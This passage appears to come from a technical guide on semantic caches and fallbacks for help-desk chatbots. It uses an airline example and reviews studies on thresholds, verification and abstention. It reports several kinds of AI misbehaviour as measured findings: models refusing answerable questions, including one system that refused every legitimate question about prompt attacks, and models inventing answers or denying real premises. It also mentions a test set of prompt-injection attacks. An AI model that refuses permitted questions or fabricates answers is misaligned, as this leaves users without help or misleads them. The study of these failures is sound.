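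A language model rated a sample of about 5,000 pairs for clarity, fluency and fit with the source, but no person checked the answers. Writing all the pairs cost about $24.50 in model fees. Checking every pair in the store would take a person more than 2,100 hours at one minute each, so a team that wants a large store with human approval has to budget mainly for the approval.

### How the threshold changes the number of errors

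The threshold affects both terms of the earlier error rate formula, E = c × m + (1 − c) × g. Lowering it raises the coverage c, so fewer questions go to the fallback, which has error rate g. But it usually also raises m, the share of accepted matches that are false.

Suppose the airline receives 1,000 questions and its fallback gets 10% of its answers wrong. The table shows three possible thresholds. The last two columns show the results if the fallback refused instead of generating an answer.

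| Threshold | Accepted matches | False matches | Errors by the fallback | Total errors | Errors with refusal | Unanswered with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 70 | 73 | 3 | 700 |
| 0.8 | 700 | 35 (5%) | 30 | 65 | 35 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 135 (15%) | 10 | 145 | 135 | 100 |

With generation as the fallback, a threshold of 0.8 gives the fewest errors. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 moves 400 questions from the fallback to the store, which gets 32 of them wrong, compared with 40 for the fallback. Lowering it to 0.7 moves another 200 questions, and the store gets 100 of those wrong, compared with 20 for the fallback. Lowering the threshold helps only if the newly accepted matches are wrong less often than the fallback would be.

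So a better fallback also calls for a stricter threshold. If the airline's model got only 5% of questions wrong, a threshold of 0.9 would produce 38 errors and one of 0.8 would produce 50. The example assumes the fallback is equally reliable at every threshold, but its error rate may rise as the threshold falls, because the questions left to the fallback are those least like anything the staff foresaw.

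If the chatbot refuses to answer below the threshold, a threshold of 0.9 gives three errors but leaves 700 passengers without an answer, while 0.8 gives 35 errors and leaves 300 unanswered. The choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If it is w times as bad, the total harm is 3w + 700 at 0.9 and 35w + 300 at 0.8, which are equal when w is 12.5. The airline should choose 0.9 if it considers a wrong answer more than 12.5 times as bad as a refusal. A wrong answer may be that bad if it concerns a rule that can make people miss flights, but this is unlikely if it concerns the size of a cabin bag.

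### Setting a threshold from labelled questions

To get such figures for its own store, a team can take several hundred real questions from its logs, including ones that the store does not cover, and record the closest entry and its score for each. A person then marks whether each entry's answer is correct and complete for the question. The team sorts the questions by score and calculates, for each possible threshold, the share of questions the system would accept and the share of accepted matches that are false.

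The team should then check the threshold on labelled questions that it did not use to choose it, because the original good result may be due to chance. In the airline example, the 1% error rate at a threshold of 0.9 comes from only three errors, so one more or fewer would change the rate by a third.

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, recommend comparing embedding models and re-rankers in the same way, by how often accepted matches are correct at each level of coverage. The usual measure uses only the score of each question's labelled partner, but a working system returns the highest-scoring entry in the whole store, which may be a different one.

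They tested nine embedding models and ten re-rankers on 74,265 pairs of sentences. One re-ranker scored 0.816 on the usual measure but only 0.290 on the new one, where a perfect model would get about 0.809. The best embedding model scored 0.445, and adding a re-ranker never improved on it. The new measure may be too harsh, since it counts a match as wrong if the system finds any stored question other than the labelled partner, even one with the same meaning. Still, a team that sets its threshold on a re-ranker's scores should check how many accepted matches are correct, as well as whether the re-ranker puts the right entry first.

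A threshold also needs rechecking when the embedding model changes, because scores differ between models. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) gives an extreme example. In one model, a cosine similarity of 0.55 was typical of a question and its nearest neighbour. In another, 0.55 was below the average for random pairs, so a threshold set there would have matched almost everything. The paper moved the threshold to 0.85, the typical nearest-neighbour score in the second model. This keeps coverage roughly the same but, as the paper notes, does not show that the matches are valid. A team that changes its model therefore has to repeat the calculation with the new scores and label any question whose closest entry has changed.

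A growing store causes a similar problem. When Schroeder and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.99 on a stream of web searches, the error rate rose as the cache filled, reaching 1.7% after 150,000 searches. A curated store grows far more slowly, but each new entry can become the closest match for questions that used to go to the fallback.

The questions can change too. In one test in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) set a threshold using the first tenth of a stream of questions and then kept it fixed. The questions arrived sorted by type, so later ones differed from those used to set the threshold, and the error rate ended at more than 11 times the 1% target. An airline that sets its threshold in a quiet month could have similar trouble during a strike.

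### A threshold for each entry

A single threshold treats all entries alike, but the risk of confusion differs between them. An entry on travelling with a cello might be safe at 0.75 because passengers ask few other questions like it, while the booking entry might need 0.97. In Schroeder and colleagues' classification test, the best thresholds for individual entries ranged from 0.71 to 1.0.

One simple improvement is to set thresholds by type of question. In *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models*, Iyengar, Kompella and colleagues (2025) suggest a higher threshold for code requests than for ordinary text, because code has to meet precise instructions. The airline could likewise be stricter about fees and deadlines than about directions to the airport.

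Iyengar and colleagues also lower the threshold when the language model is slow or expensive, and adjust it according to whether users are satisfied with stored answers. These rules suit a cache meant to save money but are riskier for a help desk, where a passenger wrongly told that changes are free has no reason to complain until she reaches the airport.

Schroeder and colleagues' system, vCache, learns a separate rule for each entry. The operator chooses a maximum error rate, δ, instead of a threshold. Whenever vCache sends a question to the language model, it compares the new answer with the one stored in the closest entry. It records the similarity score and whether the two answers agreed. From these records, it estimates the probability p that the entry's answer is correct for a question with similarity s:

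p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number t is the similarity at which the answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and γ controls how steeply the curve rises. With few records, the estimate is uncertain, so vCache uses a pessimistic value of p.

It then decides partly at random. The probability of using the stored answer is

u = δ / (1 − p)

or 1 if the formula gives a larger number. Schroeder and colleagues treat the model's new answers as correct, so an error requires both that vCache uses the stored answer and that this answer is wrong. The probability of both is u × (1 − p), and the formula keeps it at or below δ. If δ is 2%, vCache always uses an answer with a 98% chance of being correct. It uses one with a 95% chance 40% of the time, and one with an 80% chance 10% of the time.

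At a help desk, this could give two passengers different answers to the same question. The airline could avoid that by using a stored answer only when p is at least 1 − δ. It would stay within the same error limit but use stored answers less often.

The table compares vCache with fixed thresholds on chatbot questions. Its last column gives wrong stored answers as a share of all questions, which corresponds to c × m in the error formula.

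| Method | Setting | Answered from the cache | Wrong stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% |
| Fixed threshold | 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% |
| vCache | Maximum error rate of 2% | 41% | 0.5% |
| vCache | Maximum error rate of 5% | 54% | 2.0% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of accepted matches that were false. This was about 6.8% with a fixed threshold of 0.99 and 1.2% with vCache set to 2%. However, the pessimistic estimate reduces the number of questions answered from the cache. A version without it answered 68% of questions from the cache with 2.1% errors, but had no guaranteed limit on errors.

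### What vCache's guarantee assumes

Schroeder and colleagues prove that vCache gives a correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − δ if questions arrive independently from a distribution that does not change and the S-shaped curve describes each entry correctly. In their proof, a stored answer is correct if it matches the one the language model would give now.

The curve can only rise, so it cannot represent an entry for which a valid question scores 0.84 and an invalid one scores 0.96. Schroeder and colleagues plotted the data for the two entries with the most records, which had 42 and 33, and both plots were roughly S-shaped. Most entries have too few records to check whether their data follow the same shape.

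Questions also change over time. Cui and colleagues tested vCache on five streams of questions, with three error limits for each. It stayed within the limit in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was on the stream sorted by type, where errors reached 1.43 times the limit.

The definition of "correct" matters most for a curated store. vCache counts a reused answer as correct if it matches what the language model would have answered. *Many Steps into One* (2026) describes a test of a cache built on vCache's method, in which 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong when compared with the known right answers. The model was wrong about as often, so the cache was faithfully repeating a poor model's answers. In a curated store, vCache's comparison can also reject right answers. If the airline's entry gives the fee as 90 euros and the model guesses 50, vCache would record the approved answer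 as an error. Staff would have to label the answers as right or wrong instead.

That would take a lot of work. Cui and colleagues found that vCache never reuses an answer until its entry has at least four labels. The airline's 400 entries would need at least 1,600 labels before all could be used, and rare questions might take years to arrive. On three streams in random order, 33% to 64% of vCache's decisions involved entries with fewer than four labels. Its error rate was only 12% to 55% of the permitted maximum, so it rejected many valid matches.

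Cui and colleagues' system, Surplus, shares labels among questions found to have the same answer. It estimates the risk of each match and accepts the least risky ones first, until the expected errors approach the limit. On the same three streams, it answered 40% more questions from the cache than vCache did and stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations. The airline could similarly share labels among all the phrasings of an entry.

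Surplus also tests a random share φ of the matches it would have accepted by sending those questions to the language model instead. If it finds A wrong stored answers, it estimates that it has served A × (1 − φ) / φ other wrong answers. For example, if it tests 5% of matches and finds four wrong answers, it has probably served about 76 more. Because the tests are random, the estimate remains unbiased even if the mix of questions changes, but it is only as accurate as the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. On web searches, Cui and colleagues found that human reviewers were stricter than the labels in the test set.

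*MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's rule but improves the similarity measure by representing each question with several embeddings. When Cui and colleagues tested it on web searches with a 1% error limit, it raised the share answered from the cache from 3.01% to 3.17%. Surplus kept the ordinary embeddings and raised that share from 2.87% to 5.95%. Even with Surplus, a cache can answer few open-ended web searches under such a strict limit. A help desk with recurring questions should be able to answer a larger share from its cache.

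### Checks after the similarity test

Embeddings can lose the detail that makes a match invalid, so further checks should use the text. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache in a PayPal system that answers employees' questions about business figures. A question about the number of active users in the first quarter of 2024 and the same question for 2025 can have a similarity above 0.95 but need different numbers.

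The cache uses similarity only to select candidates, then runs four more checks. The two questions must refer to the same things, such as the same region and period. They must ask for the same kind of analysis, since looking up a figure differs from comparing two. They must agree in direction, so that a question about growth does not get an answer about decline. The stored answer must also still be current. If any check fails, the system answers the question from scratch. The fastest checks run first, and together they add about 20 milliseconds.

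Rathore and colleagues tested the cache on 200 questions. It should have found a stored answer for 54 of them, and it did for 47. It correctly found no match for the other 146, although all of them would have passed on similarity alone. The seven missed questions were rewordings that scored below the similarity threshold, and therefore below all 146 invalid questions. Any threshold low enough to admit the seven would also have admitted the 146.

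The researchers chose invalid questions that resembled stored ones but differed in ways the checks were built to detect. The result shows that the checks work as intended, but it is little help in estimating the error rate in ordinary use. The 200 questions were also variations on only 50 originals, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate ones would. Even with 146 independent successes, the true error rate could still be about 2%.

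Similar checks would help the airline with its two 24-hour rules. A program could look for "booking" or "departure" in the question, or everyday equivalents such as "bought" and "leaves", and compare the result with the entry's scope conditions. Somebody has to write and maintain those lists, which can be long: PayPal's system uses more than 150 groups of equivalent terms. The checks will also miss any difference that nobody thought of, so staff should review false matches regularly and add to the lists.

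Chakraborty and colleagues use a stricter test for short, repetitive instructions. Their system, GenCache, stores a pattern such as "buy (item) from Amazon" and reuses a solution only if the new instruction fits the pattern. It then inserts the new item, so a request for a USB-C cable no longer returns batteries. They say GenCache is less suitable for free conversation, where wording varies too much. It could still suit a few help desk questions with a fixed form, such as asking for a flight's status by its number.

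A language model can check differences that no one has listed. It reads the question, the stored question and the stored answer, and replies only yes or no, so it cannot add anything to the answer the passenger receives. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports a small test in which Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human labels on 99 of 100 borderline pairs. The choice of model matters, however. When Cui and colleagues replaced a small judge model with a larger one, the larger model accepted fewer matches, and both caches they tested answered only 44% to 62% as many questions as before.

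A model's check adds a delay, so *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching* runs it in the background and reuses an approved match only when a similar question comes again. That suits a busy cache, but a help desk can also limit the delay by accepting matches with very high scores after the quick checks, rejecting those with low scores, and using the model only for those in between. If the fallback is generation, these borderline questions would have needed a model anyway. Checking first saves time whenever the model accepts the match, because a yes is much shorter than a full answer.

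Outdated answers need a separate check. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) found that such a check reduced the rate of outdated answers by 11.6 percentage points compared with using similarity alone. Their cache has to estimate the risk that an answer from the web is out of date, whereas the airline can read the expiry date in the entry.

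Completeness is harder to check. For a question with two parts, Iyengar and colleagues combine several stored answers if each entry's similarity exceeds a low threshold and the sum of the similarities exceeds a high one. But for the passenger who wants to change tomorrow's flight and bring a dog, two entries about flight changes could pass this test without either mentioning the dog. Splitting the question first and requiring a valid match for each part would be safer.

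## Choosing what the system does when nothing matches

When the system rejects every entry, it still has to send the user something. Suppose a passenger asks, "Can I take my surfboard on tomorrow's flight?", and none of the airline's 400 entries mentions surfboards. The airline has six main options, which it can combine.

| Fallback | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A model answers from its training. | The passenger always gets an answer at once. | The fee may be another airline's, or invented. |
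| A model answers from the closest passages in the airline's documents. | The baggage rules may cover surfboards even though nobody has written an entry about them. | If they don't, the model may apply the rule for skis. |
| A model answers from a web search. | The search can find recent information that the airline never wrote down. | It can also find old forum posts and other airlines' rules. |
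| The system asks the passenger a question. | The reply may turn a vague question into one that an entry answers. | It wastes the passenger's time if the store has no answer. |
| The system refuses. | The passenger hears nothing false. | The passenger still doesn't know what to do with the surfboard. |
| The system passes the question to a member of staff. | A person can find out, and the answer can become a new entry. | It costs staff time, and the passenger may have to wait. |

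The choice of fallback matters because the fallback handles the questions nobody prepared for. In the first airline example, the fallback answered only 300 of 1,000 questions but made 30 of the 51 errors.

### Cancer questions outside the curated source

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested three of these options on 62 questions in Japanese. Half had answers on the Cancer Information Service, a website that medical professionals write and review for Japan's National Cancer Center. The other half came from concerns people had posted on Yahoo's question-and-answer site, and the researchers confirmed that the cancer website did not cover them.

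The researchers built six chatbots by pairing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each with the cancer website, Google results or no source. A model wrote every answer, so even the chatbots that used the curated website were ordinary RAG systems. The researchers instructed the models to say so if they did not know the answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or unsupported claims that could cause medical harm.

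The table gives the number of questions out of 31 in each group.

| Source | Model | Covered: declined | Covered: hallucinated | Not covered: declined | Not covered: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website | GPT-4 | 9 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Cancer website | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 2 | 31 | 0 |
| Google | GPT-4 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Google | GPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| None | GPT-4 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
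| None | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

The chatbots that used the cancer website declined every question it did not cover. On the covered questions, they hallucinated 0% and 6% of the time, but GPT-4 also declined nine questions that the website could have answered. Without a source, the models answered everything and hallucinated on 37% and 40% of all 62 questions.

Across all the uncovered questions, including those they declined to answer, the Google chatbots hallucinated 19% and 35% of the time. Of the answers they gave, 6 of 16 (38%) and 11 of 22 (50%) contained hallucinations. These higher rates matter more to a user who has received an answer.

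If a developer had used the cancer website for the questions it covered and Google as the fallback for the rest, the fallback would have produced all six hallucinations with GPT-4 and 11 of the 13 with GPT-3.5.

The uncovered questions do not seem to have been harder than the covered ones, since the models without a source did slightly better on them. The web pages are a more likely cause. When asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer, for example, both Google chatbots recommended turkey tail, a claim the researchers classed as unsupported by evidence. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the search results contained misinformation, but they did not check the pages.

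GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are now old, and the groups were small, so these rates are a poor guide to a chatbot built today. The study is more useful for showing how much the choice of source can change the same model's response to a question.

It also contains a good example of a refusal, in response to a question asking for a hospital in a district of Sapporo that treats bile duct cancer. Without a source, both models gave a list that included a nonexistent hospital. GPT-3.5 with the cancer website replied that the text did not contain this information and suggested contacting a cancer consultation centre, whose staff could help find a hospital.

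### Whether the closest passages contain the answer

If the fallback generates answers from the airline's documents, the system needs to check whether the passages it found are enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question Q and a retrieved text C as having sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

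A text can be relevant without being sufficient. The rule for skis is relevant to the surfboard question but does not answer it, while a rule for all sports equipment would. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is also insufficient. In one of Joren and colleagues' examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text gives only the city, Paris, which could be Paris, Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, because that implies Paris, France.

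Applying this definition doesn't require the right answer, so a system can use it on live questions. But the text can meet the definition and still be wrong. An outdated baggage fee counts as sufficient context, so the system still needs expiry dates to catch it.

Joren and colleagues had a language model make the judgement. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the text, instructions and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 87% without the example.

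That accuracy may be less reassuring in a fallback, where most of the passages will be insufficient. The published figures imply that the model wrongly passed 4 of the 53 insufficient cases and wrongly rejected 4 of the 62 sufficient ones. Suppose 300 of the airline's questions reach the fallback and the documents answer 60 of them. At the same error rates, the model would pass about 56 of those 60 and about 18 of the other 240. Roughly a quarter of the questions it passed would have no answer in the documents.

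Joren and colleagues also found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often gave wrong answers instead of declining when given insufficient text. Retrieval made all three decline less often. Claude's rate of declining fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that fall is desirable, because the rates cover all questions, including those whose answers retrieval supplied. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may also make a model more confident.

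The models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient text. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training or could produce it by guessing, as with a yes-or-no question. At other times, the text supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest in training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against declining every time the text is insufficient. They combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence estimate to predict which answers would be wrong, and had the system decline when the risk was too high. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

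A help desk has less reason to keep these correct answers, because the system cannot distinguish them from wrong ones. The airline could therefore decline to answer whenever the judge finds the text insufficient, and use low model confidence only as a further reason to decline.

### How often current models decline

The models in that study date from 2024, but more recent ones still often fail to decline when they lack an answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, which contained answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about things documented only later.

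One unanswerable question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without the wiki, invented a number. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and therefore gave no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and do not count it as declining to answer, because the model had no basis for saying that the item did not exist. A help-desk chatbot that did the same could tell passengers that a fare introduced last week does not exist.

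| Retrieval | Admitted lacking the answer | Denied the premise | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 32.4% | 24.3% |
| Five passages | 56.4% | 13.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 17.5% | 69.3% |

Retrieval made the models much better at identifying questions they could not answer, but letting them search again undid part of the gain and barely improved their accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first declined a question about a Sulfur Cube, then searched further and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. In a test of 11 models, retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered the share of questions they declined from 56.8% to 51.7%. More text gives a model more material that looks like an answer, so a longer search does not necessarily make a help desk's fallback safer.

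Guesses were rarely correct. Without retrieval, the best model scored only 19.8% on the unanswerable questions, probably by applying older rules of the game.

Results varied widely between models. With five passages, Gemma 4 31B declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini declined about 70% of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen3-Next 80B declined only 13.0%. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so a team should check the model it plans to use.

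Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *RefusalBench*, which tested more than 30 models on deliberately flawed texts. When the task involved several documents, even leading models were right less than half the time about whether to refuse, and neither model size nor longer reasoning helped.

Models also decline questions they could answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a large Qwen3 model did this 12% of the time, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to do it more. Training a model to decline can make this worse. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model whose developers had trained it this way. It declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

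### Telling the model to stay within the text

Thakur and colleagues allowed the models to use their own knowledge as well as the wiki. A help desk can forbid this, and in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) found that one sentence can make a large difference. He gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions, and the texts did not cover some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether her degree qualifies, what English score she needs and whether her average is high enough, but the text covers only the first two.

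Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added a sentence telling them to answer only from the text and to say when it did not cover a part. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts that the text did cover, while Claude never did.

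The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. For example, one answer gave 6.5 as the score needed, when the text said that most programmes require it. When a stronger model judged the answers, it found unsupported additions in 17% and 19% of the covered parts, even with the new instruction. It also found a few more filled gaps than the first judge, at 2% and 9%.

This pilot used 30 cases, all written by one person, and the texts were short. The instruction may work less well when a search returns something that seems to fit. Mohammadi cites a study by Setiawan (2026) in which telling small models to abstain worked when evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading. The airline's fallback will often receive misleading evidence, because the closest passage to a question about late changes may be the rule for recent bookings.

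Stricter instructions can also reduce the number of useful answers. When Thakur and colleagues tried RefusalBench's prompt, which limits models to the supplied text, the models declined many answerable questions. A team should therefore test its own wording both on questions the knowledge base covers and on questions it doesn't.

For the uncovered ones, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the store. Any attempt to answer one counts as a violation, even if the answer is true, because the model went beyond its sources. The airline could write some about surfboards and run them whenever it changes its model or instructions. It would have to replace them once staff added an entry on surfboards.

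### Searching the web

A web search can fill gaps in the store, but it replaces sources the staff chose with whatever a search engine ranks highly. The Google chatbots in the cancer study show the risk. The airline could reduce that risk by searching only its own website and those of the airports it serves, though an old page on any of them could still be wrong.

Krishnan (2025), in *Beyond Component Strength*, tested a system that searched the web only when its own 57 documents, on subjects such as geography and history, seemed inadequate. If the best similarity score was below 0.6, the system added web results to the local ones. One model then wrote an answer, and another checked the answer's claims against the sources.

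Only 15 of the 50 test questions were ordinary factual ones. Ten were legitimate questions about attacks on chatbots, such as what a prompt injection is, and 25 were actual attacks. On the 25 legitimate questions, the system searched the web 40% of the time. Searching the web did not change its refusal rate, which stayed at 40%.

The refusals explain why the result is weak evidence about web search. Before Krishnan added the search, the system refused all ten questions about attacks, which accounts for the whole 40%. It must therefore have already answered all 15 factual questions, although the documents covered only eight of them. A model can easily answer questions such as the capital of France from its training, but information missing from a help desk's documents is usually much harder to guess.

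Krishnan also tested a full version with web search, two checking models and a threshold that varied with the difficulty of the question. He reports that refusals fell from 40% to 2%, but the 40% is for the 25 legitimate questions and the 2% is for all 50, including the attacks. The full version also has a recorded hallucination rate of 40%. Krishnan attributes such figures to the checking models marking harmless replies like "I don't have enough information" as unsupported claims. If that explains the full version's rate too, those replies were refusals, and its refusal rate was about 42%. The study therefore does not show that the full version answered more questions.

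The extra steps also slowed responses. The average response took 5.2 seconds without web search, 6.0 seconds with it, and 23.4 seconds in the full version, partly because that version ran additional measurements.

### Ana and the appeal of generated answers

Ana is a chatbot for people in Peru who care for a relative with dementia. *Designing AI-Powered Chatbots for Dementia Care in Peru* (Espinoza, Cook and colleagues, 2025) compares a scripted version of Ana with one that could also generate answers. Both used questions and answers that were based on a Peruvian manual and an American care programme and had been verified by Peruvian dementia experts.

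Both versions first look for the stored question most similar to the user's. If the similarity is at least 0.9, they return the verified answer to that stored question, adding details such as "your mother" where they fit. Otherwise, they look for the most relevant document in the store. If its relevance score is at least 0.8, the scripted version says it cannot answer but links to the document, while the generative version gives the document and the question to GPT-3.5, which writes an answer that nobody has checked. If no document reaches 0.8, both versions apologise and say they cannot answer.

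Seven carers, all women, tried both versions and rated them from 1 to 5. All seven preferred the generative one, even though they knew its answers might be wrong.

| Question to carers | Scripted | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Did you feel understood? | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Was it empathetic? | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Is it knowledgeable? | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Is it useful for you? | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Can you trust it? | 4.4 | 4.9 |

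The differences in usefulness and trust were not statistically significant, but the other three were. *Supporting dementia caregivers in Peru through chatbots* (Espinoza, Cook and colleagues, 2023) reports the same preference in an earlier test with five carers.

This is weak evidence for generation as a fallback. The carers liked the generative version mainly because it had a feature, missing from the scripted version, that let them talk about their feelings and replied sympathetically. Everyone tried the scripted version first and then asked the generative one the same questions, so the order may have influenced the ratings. Most carers asked only two or three questions, and the ratings did not measure whether the answers were correct.

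Still, the study shows why a team may feel pressure to generate answers. Users can see at once that a refusal is unhelpful, but they may never find out that a fluent answer was wrong. A team can relieve some of this pressure without generating facts, for example by writing warmer refusals or by letting a model respond to a user's feelings while taking any advice from approved entries. Sympathetic replies need their own safeguards, since Espinoza and colleagues warn that an insensitive one could harm somebody in distress.

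### Asking the user or handing over to a person

After each answer, Ana asks whether it has answered the question and, if not, invites the carer to ask again. Asking again helps only if different wording would match an entry. All the carers wanted to know in advance what kinds of questions Ana could answer, because they had wasted time finding out. A refusal that lists the subjects the knowledge base covers could save some of that time.

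A specific question is usually better than an invitation to rephrase. If a passenger asks about changes "within 24 hours", the system can ask whether she means after booking or before departure, then use her reply to select the entry. It can take both options from the entries' scope conditions, so no model has to write them. A question wouldn't help with the surfboard, because the store has no entry for it.

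In that case, a person may be the only reliable source. Espinoza and colleagues interviewed carers and dementia experts, and both groups wanted Ana to offer contact with a human. The experts stressed that the system has to recognise when it has reached its limit. One carer thought the emotional burden could become too heavy for a chatbot to handle.

A handover works only if somebody is available to take it. Community health workers in Peru said that older people they referred to health services almost never reached those services, which lacked resources. The experts also objected to a menu option called "alert an emergency", because a user might think it called an ambulance. They suggested "get emergency contacts", which describes what the option would do.

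Staff time limits how often the airline can hand questions over to a person. If 300 questions reach the fallback and each takes five minutes, staff need 25 hours to answer them. The chatbot could first ask the passenger to clarify when two entries fit equally well, then generate an answer if the airline's documents are sufficient and the subject is low-risk. It would refuse the rest, and offer a handover when a passenger is about to travel or could lose money. The surfboard question qualifies for a handover because the flight leaves tomorrow.

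### Generating first and checking the risk afterwards

*Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot of the same name for exploring archives of the civil rights movement in South Carolina. In a hybrid version, Llama 3.1 8B answers every question first, reversing the usual order. The system then uses a list of sensitive terms to estimate how risky the question is, and also estimates its confidence in the answer. If the risk is low and the confidence high, it returns the generated answer. Otherwise, it turns to a rule-based program that gives controlled answers with their sources.

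Aydin and colleagues compared this hybrid with the rule-based program alone and with several versions of Llama, using 50 factual questions and 10 that called for judgement, such as whether it had been necessary to found a particular political party. For the judgement questions, three history students wrote answers, a history scholar combined them and another expert evaluated the result. The researchers measured how closely each system's wording resembled the reference answers. On the factual questions, the rule-based program did best and the hybrid came second. Both also did well on the judgement questions.

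These results are not surprising, because the developers had trained the rule-based program on the scenario questions from which the test came, so it could retrieve answers it already had. The comparison does not show how the systems handle questions the experts had not answered, which are the ones a fallback is for. The measures also favoured answers close in length to the reference answers. One version of Llama scored poorly on the factual questions, probably because it wrote several sentences where the reference had a few words.

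Because the hybrid generates first, it can return a generated answer even when an expert has already approved an excellent one, as long as the question looks harmless and the system is confident. Yet Aydin and colleagues, in stating the problem, call for using the approved answer whenever one matches. At the airline, "Can I still change tomorrow's flight?" contains no obviously sensitive word, so a confident model could get the fee wrong even though the knowledge base has the right entry. Generating first is better suited to open-ended exploration, where most questions have no approved answer and a cautious system would refuse too often.

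A help desk could still use the risk check. When the search finds no match, the chatbot could generate answers about what to see at a destination but refuse questions about visas or medical conditions. The list of sensitive terms would need the same upkeep as the lists of equivalent words used to check matches.

### Telling the user which route produced the answer

An approved answer and a generated one can look identical on the screen, but a label lets the passenger tell them apart. The label above an approved answer might read "Approved by the ticketing department on 3 January", and the one above a generated answer might read "Written automatically from our baggage rules. No member of staff has checked it." The program chooses which route to take, so it can attach the label itself without relying on the model to describe its own answer.

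An answer with several parts may need more than one label. Mohammadi points out that when a model adds to an answer taken from a text, the reader cannot tell which sentences came from the text. If a user asks about changing a flight and about a surfboard, and an entry answers the first question while a model answers the second, the system should show the two answers separately.

All the carers who tried Ana valued seeing where its information came from and said this made them trust the answers more. But Ding and colleagues (2025), cited by Aydin and colleagues, found that citations significantly increased trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random. A link to the baggage rules under a generated answer may therefore make the answer seem as reliable as an approved one, even if the rules don't support it.

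Warnings may have less effect than sources. The carers said the scripted version of Ana would be more trustworthy for information, yet on average they rated the generative version slightly higher for trust. There were only seven carers and the versions differed in other ways, so this does not show that warnings fail, but the airline should not rely on a label to make passengers check a generated fee. It could test the wording by showing people the same wrong answer with different labels and recording how many would act on it. For fees and deadlines, where acting on a wrong answer is expensive, refusing or handing over is safer than generating an answer with a warning.

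## Keeping rewritten and generated answers within the evidence

Even when the search finds a correct, current entry, a model can introduce errors by rewriting it. A model can also make errors when writing a new answer from the airline's documents. Several safeguards reduce this risk, but each misses some kinds of error.

### How an answer departs from a correct source

The airline's entry on recent bookings reads, "You can change your flight free of charge on our website within 24 hours of booking, unless it departs in less than 24 hours." A passenger writes in the afternoon, "I booked this morning for tomorrow at 7. Can I switch to a later flight?" The model receives the entry and replies, "Yes! You booked today, so you can change your flight free of charge on our website." The reply leaves out the exception for flights departing in less than 24 hours, which applies to this passenger.

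A model can depart from the same entry in other ways:

| Error | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| Changed number | "You can change your flight free of charge within 48 hours of booking, unless it departs in less than 24 hours." |
| Merged entries | "A change within 24 hours of booking is free, but you can make it only at the airport desk." |
| Addition from training | "Changes are free within 24 hours of booking, and we refund any difference in fare." |
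| Training preferred to the entry | "Changes are free only if you booked at least seven days before departure." |

The merged answer mentions the airport desk, which belongs in the rule on late changes. In the last answer, the model replaced the airline's condition with one it learned from another airline's rules.

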